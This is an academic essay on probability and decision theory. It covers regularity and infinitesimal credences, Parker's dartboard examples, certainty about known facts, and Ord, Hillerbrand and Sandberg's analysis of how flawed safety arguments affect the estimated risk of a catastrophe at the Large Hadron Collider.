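Matthew Parker designed the examples in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* to avoid the objections to Williamson. They need only a single throw of a dart. Suppose a spoke runs from the centre of the board to its edge, with another spoke one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on forever. No two spokes coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the whole pattern by one radian moves each spoke to the place of the next one, which gives the original pattern without its first spoke.

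If probabilities are regular, a whole is always more likely than a part of it, because the remainder is possible and so has positive probability. The dart is therefore more likely to hit the original pattern than the rotated one, even though the two differ only by a turn of the board. No regular probability that covers such patterns can treat all directions alike, even if the thrower favours none. The standard theory avoids this problem by giving both patterns probability zero.

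A defender might say that the two patterns should differ in probability, since the rotated pattern is part of the original. Parker therefore gives other examples in which a set and its rotated copy do not overlap at all. We can make one from the spokes by leaving out the centre point and drawing a third pattern with spokes at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 radians and so on. This pattern overlaps neither of the other two, but it can be made by turning the original half a radian one way or the rotated pattern half a radian the other way. Since the first two patterns have different probabilities, the third cannot have the same probability as both.

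None of this makes regularity inconsistent. Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers have developed a theory of regular probabilities that assigns a value to every set of outcomes. But in their theory, rotating the dartboard changes the probability of some sets. For beliefs about a dart thrown at random, that seems worse than giving a possible event probability zero.

### Whether larger number systems help

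Hájek describes the debate as an arms race. Opponents of regularity point to an uncountable set of outcomes, and defenders respond with hyperreal probabilities. The opponents then imagine a dart thrown at a line that itself contains all the hyperreal points between 0 and 1. Each point lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width. If an interval's probability equals its width, the point's probability must be smaller than every positive infinitesimal in the system, so it is zero again, and the defenders need a still larger system. Alexander Pruss proved in 2013 that regularity fails whenever there are more outcomes than available probability values, provided every set of outcomes gets a value.

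Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, strengthened this result by proving that regularity fails even when there are only as many outcomes as values. Their proof uses a theorem implicit in a 1904 paper by Ernst Zermelo. The theorem concerns any rule that assigns a member of a collection to every set of members of that collection. We can start with the empty set and repeatedly add the member that the rule assigns to the set built so far, through infinitely many steps if necessary. The collection has only so many members, so at some stage the rule must produce one that it has produced before. The set at that stage then has the same value as a smaller set it contains, from the earlier stage. Regular probabilities must give a set a higher value than any smaller set it contains, so they cannot follow such a rule.

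Mancosu and Massas also show that a hyperreal system of a given size can supply regular probabilities for all sets of outcomes exactly when it is larger than the collection of outcomes. Their result assumes the generalized continuum hypothesis, a common assumption about the sizes of infinite sets. Any given problem therefore has a large enough system, though no single system is large enough for every problem. This supports a proposal by Thomas Hofweber, who discusses the size argument against infinitesimals in *Cardinality Arguments* (2014). Hofweber would choose the number system after seeing which events need probabilities. Hájek objects that the usual kind of theory starts by choosing the numbers, and that it is unclear how even to state the addition rule before then. His objection shows that Hofweber's approach is unusual, but not that it is incoherent.

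Easwaran worries instead about what could make a person's credence one infinitesimal rather than another. He assumes that people's credences depend on physical facts, that real numbers can describe those facts, and that the dependence is not extraordinarily complicated. But set theory cannot prove that any function takes real numbers to infinitesimals without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without saying how to construct them. He concludes that nothing about a person's brain or surroundings could give her an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary event. The argument depends on physics and the philosophy of mind, as he acknowledges, but it would be strange to reject his assumptions because of a rule of rationality.

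### Telling the possible from the impossible

If "heads forever" and "heads and not heads" both have credence zero, a person seems equally confident of both. Easwaran replies that her credences only partly describe her state of mind, which also includes a set of possibilities she has not ruled out. The endless run is one of these possibilities, but a contradiction is true in none of them. He therefore suggests that A is more likely than B if A has the higher credence or if B is a proper part of A. This makes the endless run more likely than the contradiction. It also makes the first coin's run from second 2 more likely than its full run. The second coin's run is neither more nor less likely than either of those, so Williamson's equation does not follow.

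Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, found a case that Easwaran's rule gets wrong. Imagine a fair lottery over all the numbers from 0 to 1. The winner is as likely to be from 0.1 to 0.2, including both ends, as from 0.8 to 0.9. Now remove the number 0.2 from the first group. If every possible winner counts for something, the first group is now less likely. But both groups still have a credence of 0.1, and neither is part of the other, so the rule doesn't distinguish them. Comparing their probabilities given that the winner is in one of the two groups doesn't help, because both are then 0.5. Thong allows that Easwaran could keep a weaker version of the rule, which would leave some comparisons open but still rank every possible event above the impossible ones.

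The ratio formula for conditional probability also fails when the condition has probability zero. It gives no answer even for the probability that a dart landed exactly on 1/2 given that it did. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), Hájek argues that the formula also has problems when the condition is a real possibility whose probability is infinitesimal, vague or missing. He therefore prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Popper did.

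### A catastrophe with probability zero

Hájek imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. He asks us to choose between getting a million dollars if it lands exactly on 1/2 and getting nothing whatever happens. The probability of hitting exactly 1/2 is zero, so both options have an expected utility of zero, but the first can never turn out worse than the second and could turn out better. Hájek prefers the first and concludes that expected utility theory, as people usually interpret it, gives the wrong answer. He also opposes regularity, and in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) he argues that it conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action.

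The same holds for losses. Suppose a bomb will destroy a city if the dart lands exactly on 1/2. If the destruction has a utility of −D, the bomb contributes 0 × −D to expected utility, which is zero for any finite D, however large. Expected utility therefore gives no reason to disarm the bomb, even if disarming it takes no effort. But if the bomb goes off whenever the dart lands within a millionth of 1/2, the probability is two in a million, and the expected loss grows with D.

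The simplest repair uses dominance as a tie-breaker. Between two options with the same expected utility, it favours the one that is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. You would then disarm the bomb if it costs nothing. Easwaran answered the betting argument with the same sort of non-numerical consideration. But dominance does not settle every tie. If you can prevent only one of two losses, $1,000 if the dart lands on 1/2 or $1 million if it lands on 1/3, neither option is at least as good in every case, so dominance does not favour preventing the larger loss.

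Lexicographic probabilities can break ties between options that differ only in an event of probability zero. They replace a person's single probability function with an ordered series of functions, and every possible event gets a positive probability somewhere in the series. She compares options by their expected utility on the first function and looks at the next only if there is a tie. Her first function might spread the dart evenly over the line, and her second might give 1/2 to each of the two special points. The options tie on the first function, but preventing the $1 million loss has much higher expected utility on the second. If she then learns that the dart hit one of the two points, she discards the first function, which gave that event zero, and uses the second. On this approach, the unlikely catastrophe affects her choice only when the options are otherwise equal, whereas lexical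 priority for a harm would put avoiding it ahead of everything else.

The third repair is nonstandard expected utility, which allows infinitesimal probabilities and utilities. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, motivates it with a bet in which you pay a friend $1,000 if a die lands on its edge and otherwise nothing happens. A real die presumably has a small positive chance of landing on its edge, but Molnar treats the chance as zero. If the probability is instead an infinitesimal ε, your expected loss is $1,000 × ε, so you should refuse the bet.

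That cost is smaller than any real sum of money. For any finite loss of L dollars, choose a whole number n larger than 100 × L. Since ε is less than 1/n, the expected loss ε × L is less than L/n, which is less than a cent. For a loss of a trillion dollars, ε only needs to be below one in 100 trillion, as every infinitesimal is. The same proof works for a thousandth of a cent, and for utilities in place of dollars. A person can therefore obey regularity, give the bomb a probability above zero, and still be right to refuse to pay a cent to disarm it.

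| Way of choosing | Disarm the bomb for free? | Disarm it for one cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility alone | Indifferent | No |
| Dominance as a tie-breaker | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic probabilities | Yes | No |
| Infinitesimal probability, finite loss | Yes | No |

Williamson argued that a person who is absolutely certain of something should accept a penny for agreeing to be tortured if it turns out false. He meant this to show that a credence of 1 requires real certainty. Easwaran replies that if torture is only finitely bad, someone whose credence is below 1 but close enough to it should take the penny too. So our horror at the offer is not evidence about the difference between zero and a tiny positive probability.

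Molnar also describes a person who will not bet her life against a penny at any finite odds, even a trillion to one, but would if the odds in her favour were infinite. She violates one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility. The axiom is that if you prefer one option to another, you can divide the possibilities into finitely many pieces so small that changing what happens in any one of them, even to your death, would not reverse your preference. She can refuse at all finite odds only if she regards death as infinitely worse than losing a penny. She would have to regard death that way whether or not she gave every possible event a probability above zero.

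## Staking everything on the date of a battle: certainty about known facts

People know when a famous battle took place because they read it somewhere and remember it, and both books and memory are sometimes wrong. Most of what people know is like this, rather than like arithmetic or the behaviour of an ideal coin. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, describes Coraline, who has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if that date is right and loses her X dollars if it is wrong, where X is a number written on a slip of paper in a sealed envelope. She saw the slip a few minutes ago, and the number was one billion, but for some odd reason she is convinced that it is ten. She accepts what looks to her like a free dollar, and she wins because the date is right.

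Weatherson calls the bet wildly irrational, because neither memory nor history books are reliable enough to justify odds of a billion to one. But he finds no fault with her belief about the battle, which was true and well founded. Her mistake was about the envelope. Someone who knew the date just as well but had the right number in mind should have turned the bet down. This is puzzling if people can be certain of what they know.

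### A penny against your life

Philosophers use such bets to argue that nobody should have a credence of 1 in an ordinary fact. Greco, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, imagines an offer to bet his life against a penny that his computer shows the right time. Applied to Agincourt, the argument uses five premises that cannot all be true:

1. You know that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415.
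2. If you know something, your credence in it is 1.
3. If your credence in the date is 1, betting your life on it for a penny has an expected utility of 1 × (a penny) − 0 × (your life), which is the value of a penny.
4. You should accept a bet whose expected utility is above zero.
5. You should not bet your life on the date for a penny.

The usual response is to reject premise 2. Rejecting premise 1 would mean giving up nearly all knowledge, since people would accept such a bet on hardly any facts. Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, similarly argues that if belief required a credence of 1, a rational person would have very few beliefs. He adds that the argument only needs credences to support bets, not to be defined as dispositions to bet.

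A credence slightly below 1 fits what sensible people do. Suppose you give one chance in a million to the battle having been in some other year. If you risk $10 to win $1, you gain almost $1 on average. If you risk a billion dollars for the same $1, you lose about $999 on average. A risk-neutral person should stop betting when the possible loss reaches about a million dollars. This case is also stronger than the penny-for-torture bet in the previous section, where horror at the offer might explain the refusal. Misprints and slips of memory are almost certainly more common than one in a billion.

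### Learning something without becoming certain of it

Premise 2 nevertheless has some support from conditionalization, which gives a credence of 1 to whatever a person learns. If Coraline learned the date from her book, her credence in it should be 1. A critic could say that she learned only that the book gives the date as 1415, which could be a misprint. But she might have misread the page, so she shouldn't be certain of what the book says either.

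Greco has a similar example. A friend tells you that a party starts at eight, and you believe it. Later you remember that it is a surprise party and that arriving late would spoil it, so you check the invitation. If you were still certain that it started at eight, checking would be pointless. Being certain only that your friend said eight leads to the same problem, because with enough at stake you might wonder whether you heard correctly.

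Jeffrey's rule, which let the gambler grow more confident of a muddy racecourse without becoming certain, stops this regress. If what you hear changes your credence in E to some number q, your new credence in any other statement H is

new Cr(H) = q × Cr(H | E) + (1 − q) × Cr(H | not-E),

where the conditional credences are your old ones. If q is 1, the second term vanishes and you have ordinary conditionalization. For the party, let E be "my friend said eight". Suppose, with invented numbers, that you are 95 per cent sure you heard "eight", and that you give 99 per cent to an eight o'clock start if your friend said so and 20 per cent if not. Your credence in an eight o'clock start becomes 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95 per cent. That is enough for making plans, but it leaves a reason to check the invitation.

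Jeffrey's rule has two drawbacks. Unlike conditionalization, it requires the number q, and hearing a friend speak doesn't give you that number. The credences you end up with can also depend on the order of your updates, because after you set your credence in E to 0.95, revising your credence in a related statement may change your credence in E again.

Greco objects to any method of updating that never rules anything out, because it would require more computation than people can do. Suppose you are unsure about 30 yes-or-no questions that bear on one another. There are 2³⁰ combinations of answers, or about a billion. If you learn 20 of the answers by conditionalization, at most 1,024 combinations remain. If you only become very confident of those 20 answers, all billion combinations remain, and you have to revise your credence in each whenever you get new evidence. The burden is lighter if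 most of the questions are unrelated, since you can then keep a separate number for each question, but a person's beliefs about the world are rarely so disconnected.

### Evidence as what a person knows

Timothy Williamson gives known facts a probability of 1 and accepts that this probability can later fall. In his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. The probability of a hypothesis on her evidence is then

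P(H | everything she knows),

where P measures how plausible hypotheses are before she has any evidence. If she knows that the battle was in 1415, that fact is part of what she conditions on, so its probability is 1. This number measures how strongly her evidence supports the date, which may differ from how sure she feels. If she forgets the date, or if a historian she trusts wrongly tells her that the book is unreliable, she may stop knowing it. The date then drops out of her evidence and its probability can fall below 1.

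But a person who uses these probabilities to calculate expected utility will stake everything on whatever she knows. *Decisions and Higher‐Order Knowledge* (2017) calls this the prodigality problem and proposes that risking more valuable goods requires higher-order knowledge, which is knowledge that you know something. You might only need to know the date to risk a dollar on it, but to risk your life you might need to know that you know it, or even to know that you know that you know it. This would block many reckless bets, since people can know things without knowing that they know them. It is less clear why extra layers of knowledge should match the odds, since someone could have several layers of knowledge about the date of Agincourt and still be foolish to bet on it at a billion to one.

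Williamson's later work *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* (2020) explains outright belief as a disposition to use a statement as a premise when deciding what to do. The disposition comes in degrees, and people may be less willing to rely on a statement when more is at stake. There may be few statements, if any, that they would rely on whatever the stakes.

This reliance differs from a high credence. Williamson's example is Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose and bets accordingly, but she reasons from the premise that its chance of losing is 0.9999, not from the premise that it will lose. So a person can know when Agincourt was and still refuse to rely on the date in an extreme bet. She needs some other number to decide when to stop relying on it, and her rate of error about such facts is an obvious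 candidate.

### The possibilities people leave out

Greco defends a stronger claim than Williamson's, that people actually have credence 1 in what they firmly believe. He argues from the limits of human thinking. A mind with unlimited memory could assign a credence to every logically possible state of the world, but people have to discard nearly all of these states before they can think about anything. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers rain and sunshine, and after hearing a forecast she gives rain a probability of 40 per cent. She doesn't assign any probability to the meteorologist being an actor.

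On this picture, people need credences only because the best action may differ between the surviving possibilities. The credences in those possibilities must add up to 1, so anything true in all of them, such as that Agincourt was in 1415, automatically gets a credence of 1.

Greco also thinks that the view explains how people talk. However many tickets a lottery has, it seems wrong to say flatly "my ticket will lose" before the result is out, though "it will almost certainly lose" is fine. If a credence of 0.9999 were enough for the flat statement, it would be acceptable in a lottery with a million tickets. A similar problem arises for an author who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. If the book makes 1,000 independent claims and she gives each a credence of 0.999, she should give only about 37 per cent to all of them being true.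 If a credence of 0.999 counts as belief, she can believe each claim while thinking that at least one is probably false, which she can't consistently do if belief requires a credence of 1.

Leaving a possibility out of one's reasoning may not mean giving it zero credence. Williamson points out that engineers calculate with Newtonian mechanics although they know it is strictly false. They leave out relativity without being sure that Newton was right. Greco could reply that they actually believe that Newton's theory is accurate enough for the job. But then a person may likewise take for granted only that the date of Agincourt is reliable enough for what she is doing.

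Someone could also accept that people have to be certain of some things but regard this as a defect, since an ideal thinker would obey regularity and everyone else should try to come close. Greco replies that such a thinker would need a complete list of possibilities from the start, including every scientific theory that anyone could ever devise. Scientists do come up with theories to which nobody had given a credence, and there may be no complete list, just as there is no largest number. A defender could add an entry for "something I haven't thought of". That avoids ruling out unknown theories, but it gives little help with updating, because it is hard to say how likely any piece of evidence would be if that entry were true. Greco doesn't claim to have shown that the ideal is impossible, but he argues that we can work out how people should reason without settling that question first.

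### When the offer reopens the question

Greco still has to explain why he would refuse the penny bet. He uses an idea from Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013), that a person's credences depend on which possibilities they take seriously at the time. Before anyone offers you a bet, you have a credence of 1 that Strasbourg is in France. When someone asks you to stake all your possessions on it, you begin to take the possibility of a mistake seriously, your credence falls below 1, and you refuse. On this account, premises 1 and 2 can both be true until the offer arrives. But the account also ties knowledge to belief and belief to a credence of 1, so after the offer you no longer know where Strasbourg is, which is odd because you have forgotten nothing. Greco mentions a milder version, on which you believe the fact for most purposes but not for betting your life.

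Clarke keeps conditionalization by giving each person two sets of credences. Global credences cover every possibility, and local credences cover only the ones the person takes seriously at the moment. Suppose someone's global credence that the battle took place in 1415 is 0.999999. If she stops taking other dates seriously, her local credence becomes 1. If the bet makes her take them seriously again, it returns to 0.999999. Her global credences determine what her local credences should be when she reconsiders a possibility she had dropped, which conditionalization alone cannot do.

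Greco compares this with conversation. Huey, Dewey and Louie are playing a board game and tell Scrooge that a die can only land on one of its six faces. Scrooge offers each of them a nickel if the die lands on a face. If it balances on an edge, they must give him the money in their piggy banks and half their earnings for life. Louie wants to play, but Huey says the die might land on its edge, and Dewey agrees. They have stopped taking six outcomes for granted, although nobody has learned anything new about dice. A stranger who offers such odds may well have a trick die, so the offer could be evidence. But Greco notes that we can imagine a Scrooge who has never seen a die and just likes the payoffs.

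Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, rejects the view that belief is certainty. One of her objections is that even before anyone offers you a bet, you don't think it fair to stake all you own against £1 that Strasbourg is in France. If credences have anything to do with the odds a person thinks fair, your credence was already below 1.

Keefe also points out that people are surer of some beliefs than of others, even when they doubt none of them. She is confident that London is in England and that Bern is in Switzerland, but she is more confident about London. Two local credences of 1 can't show this difference. Clarke's global credences could, but then they, rather than the local credences, seem to be the person's real degrees of confidence.

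Her other cases suggest that confidence doesn't depend only on the range of possibilities a person takes seriously. A pessimist and an optimist can have the same unlikely disaster in mind and differ in how much it worries them. A careful author who considers possible errors one by one may become more confident of her claim, because she finds a reason to rule out each.

These objections seem right about what a credence is. They count less against Greco's account of how people think, because he could say that Keefe is describing what people would conclude if they stopped to consider the question. Clarke and Staffel (2024) continue the disagreement in *Are Credences Different From Beliefs?*, where Julia Staffel responds to Clarke's claim that credence generalizes belief by arguing that we should distinguish mental states from the models that represent them. Her distinction helps here because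 a decision table with no column for other dates gives 1415 a probability of 1, even though the person who drew it may still be able to doubt the date.

### Zero as a working assumption

Both sides can accept that people ignore unlikely possibilities when little depends on them, and should consider them again when a lot does. Assigning zero probability to an ordinary fact being false is then a working assumption.

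Suppose an engineer's geological map shows solid rock under a building site, and such maps are wrong about one time in 10,000. Drilling a test hole costs $5,000 and would reveal a mistake in time. If she is building a shed that would cost $2,000 to replace, relying on the map costs 20 cents on average, so she can treat an error as impossible. If she is building a dam whose collapse would cost $10 billion, relying on the map costs $1 million on average, and she should drill. The test is worth its price once the possible loss exceeds $50 million. Someone who ignored every probability below one in 1,000 would skip the test for the dam too.

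The engineer can reopen the question without committing to unlimited spending. Suppose the hole shows solid rock and the chance of a mistake falls to one in ten million. The expected loss is then $1,000, which doesn't justify another $5,000 hole if she cares only about expected costs. She is still not certain, and she would have a reason to drill again if the possible loss were a thousand times larger.

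In practice, it is hard for a person to notice when to reopen a question she isn't thinking about. Weatherson says that she can't consciously weigh whether to drop a belief, because doing so already calls the belief into doubt. He thinks she needs a habit of vigilance, an idea he takes from the psychologist Dan Sperber and colleagues, that makes her reconsider when the stakes are high. The engineer could build this habit by deciding in advance to drill for any structure whose failure would cost more than $50 million. But vigilance depends on being right about the stakes. Coraline would have reconsidered the date if she had remembered the billion, and an engineer who doesn't know about the town downstream may never think to check the map.

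### Whether credence should depend on stakes

The size of a possible disaster is not a reason to think it more likely. If the engineer doubled her probability of a mistake in the map whenever the possible loss doubled, her expected loss would quadruple, because she would be counting the size of the disaster twice. The working-assumption view avoids this double counting because the stakes determine only whether she considers a mistake at all. Once she does, she should use a probability of one in 10,000 whether the loss is $100 million or $10 billion, since the evidence about maps is the same.

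The standard theory of credence, which comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is stricter. It assumes that a credence stays the same whatever is at stake, as Armendt (2008) notes in *Stake-Invariant Belief*. Armendt leaves open whether we should model belief this way, but he lists several related things that may properly vary with the stakes, including choosing, accepting, asserting and knowing. We could therefore say that the engineer's credence in a mistake is one in 10,000 throughout and that only her willingness to accept the map varies. That description seems better for judging risks, because she doesn't have to say that the danger appeared when the plans changed from a shed to a dam. Still, as Greco points out, she may not have had any such number in mind until she needed one.

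A person who really switches between zero and one in 10,000 can also lose money for certain. Suppose a bookmaker asks her to sell tickets that each pay $1 if the map is wrong. One ticket is a trivial risk, so she treats a mistake as impossible and sells the ticket for a thousandth of a cent. She does this a million times and collects $10. She then sees that she would owe $1 million if the map were wrong, so she goes back to a probability of one in 10,000, which gives an expected loss of $100. She therefore accepts when the bookmaker offers to cancel all the tickets for $90, and she has lost $80 whether the map is right or wrong.

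She would have avoided the loss by adding up everything that depended on the map before deciding whether to doubt it. The total matters when many people share an assumption. Suppose a million households build on the same map, which has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, and a mistake would cost each of them $2,000. No household has reason to pay for a test hole on its own. Together, though, they stand to lose $2 billion, an expected loss of $200,000, so they should pay for a hole if one would settle the question for all of them.

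## The Large Hadron Collider: a safety report that rules out catastrophe

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 17 miles long in which beams of protons or lead nuclei collide at almost the speed of light. Opponents went to court in Hawaii and in Europe because they feared that the collisions would destroy the planet, as Ronald Bailey reported in Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. CERN's physicists had an argument that this could not happen, and everyone's safety seemed to depend on whether that argument was right.

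### What the physicists argued

Two dangers got most of the attention. One was a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and swallow it. Under the standard theory of gravity, the collider is far too weak to make a black hole, but some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow one to form. The other was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might turn every nucleus it touched into more strange matter.

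Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's official assessment, began with cosmic rays, particles from space that sometimes hit the Earth with far more energy than the collider can produce. About 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the collider's two main detectors over its planned life, so the Earth had already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

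This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at enormous speed. Two beams colliding head-on can create something that hardly moves. A black hole from a cosmic ray might therefore pass harmlessly through the Earth, while one from the collider might stay there and grow.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued that a microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking predicted, though no experiment has directly detected Hawking radiation. If it did not evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made. A dangerous black hole would have to be stable and yet lose its charge, but the process that removes charge relies on much the same physics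 as evaporation.

Giddings and Mangano then supposed that stable, neutral black holes exist anyway. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, could stop even these. How fast such a black hole would grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow to a noticeable size. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. These ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at any distance.

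For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues relied mainly on experience with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American machine that had been colliding heavy nuclei since 2000. The collisions reach more than a trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of a strangelet forming at that temperature to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. They concluded there was "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee endorsed this conclusion in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, after a review by a panel of five physicists.

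### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose experts report a risk of one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that their argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

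If the experts report instead that the disaster is impossible, they have shown only that P(X | A) is zero, and the second term does not change. The table uses the same two one-in-a-thousand figures throughout.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| zero | 1 in a million |

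So the correction matters only when the reported risk is very small and a great deal is at stake. Hardly anyone would care about an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a large database of biomedical papers, which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The analysts estimated that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine. For arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues use evidence from hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases even though a patient's life may depend on it. They suggest an error rate of one in a thousand for each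 simple calculation in a risk assessment.

They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate (T is the statement that it is adequate), the model may leave out something important (M), or someone may have miscalculated (C). If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory didn't include heat from radioactivity, which was then unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

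Physicists had already made mistakes about collider safety. One calculation for RHIC put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year, but it took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated limit. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

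### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the point more generally in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose a model built from polling data gives an incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election, and you know nothing else about the race. You should be much less confident than that, because programmers make mistakes in far more than one model in a billion. Alexander calls the model's number the internal confidence and yours the external confidence.

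The model might instead underestimate the incumbent's chances. But if you stop trusting a model, you go back to what you would have believed without it, which for an election is near 50 per cent. In a lottery where a billion people hold one ticket each, though, you should give Bob one chance in a billion even if you suspect that the draw is rigged, because you have no reason to think it is rigged for Bob.

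Alexander's most extreme example comes from a creationist, who calculated that the proteins of a living cell would come together by chance once in 10 to the power 4,478,296 tries. The creationist concluded, at those odds, that God made the cell. Alexander allows that the arithmetic may be right. The mistake was to leave out the chance that life began in some way the calculation did not describe. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that would rule out odds anywhere near so high.

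People who trusted the collider made a milder version of the same mistake. Some argued online from cosmic rays alone and put the risk at figures such as one in 10²⁵, but their argument did not account for speed. Alexander says that someone who is 99 per cent sure of an argument can use it to cut her probability by a factor of about 100, not 10²⁰.

### The number nobody can look up

P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is the weak point of the method. Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" what it should be, and they use one in a thousand only as an illustration. Anders Sandberg had conceded before their paper appeared, in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), that it was unclear what the right kind of estimate would look like.

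Alexander suggests setting P(X | not A) to the probability you would have had without the argument. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't fit well with error rates from retractions and dosing charts, because those rates count all sorts of errors, and many flawed arguments have true conclusions. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument about RHIC, they got a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original. If P(not A) includes every mistake of that kind, P(X | not A) has to be small to match.

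It may be easier to ask how often experts would produce a convincing safety argument for something dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one proposed disaster in a thousand is real, and that experts wrongly clear one in a thousand of the real ones. If they nearly always clear the harmless ones, the chance that a cleared experiment is dangerous is about one in a million. This is the same answer as before, but the second figure now covers only cases in which experts clear a real danger. Nobody has good data on that error rate, but Castle Bravo shows that it isn't zero, even among able physicists who know that lives are at stake.

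Even if the collider's safety argument is flawed, black holes could cause a disaster only if extra dimensions exist and make gravity strong at the energies the machine can reach. Giddings and Mangano also calculate that most of the black holes would be moving fast enough to escape the Earth. These are reasons to put P(X | not A) well below one in a thousand for black holes, but they don't apply to dangers nobody has thought of.

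### Whether the formula forbids everything

Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, to an audience that included Michelangelo Mangano of CERN. According to Bailey, Mangano objected furiously that he could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error "to everything". The physicist Sean Carroll (2008) made the same complaint in *Talking About LHC Safety*, using a jar of tomato sauce as his example. He argued that no careful scientist can be absolutely sure the jar doesn't contain a mutant virus that will wipe out humanity, and that the pleasure of the sauce is small, but that it would be mad to eat the pasta plain for that reason.

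Ord and colleagues consider the similar case of dropping a pencil. Since nobody can describe how a falling pencil could destroy the world, holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it. Only the difference between the two risks should affect your choice, so they cancel out. Carroll similarly jokes that invisible aliens might destroy the Earth if we *don't* turn the collider on.

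A virus in a jar of sauce is at least a possible mechanism for catastrophe. But people open millions of jars every day. If each carried a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, the world would have ended long ago, and we would also have seen many smaller outbreaks. So the numbers from the collider example cannot apply to jars. A new kind of experiment has no such record, so the formula applies more strongly to it.

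It therefore counts only against new activities with a believable route to a disaster that inaction would avoid. When Bailey asked Ord for another experiment to which he would apply the analysis, Ord could not think of one. The first atomic bomb test would have been a good answer, because physicists had considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent repeats a report that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have called it off if the chance were above three in a million.

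### How separate arguments shrink the remainder

More arguments can't bring P(not A) to zero, since each new one may also be flawed, but they can make the chance that all of them are flawed very small. Suppose three independent arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is one in a thousand, the overall chance is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept such a remaining risk when it is small enough relative to what is at stake.

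Independence is hard to achieve, as it was for the person who repeated a calculation while tired. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a shared mistake defeats all three arguments, the total rises to about one in ten million. Adding more arguments that share the mistake will not lower that total. Kent notes that the theoretical case for RHIC's safety and the limits drawn from astronomy were not independent, because the limits also relied on theory.

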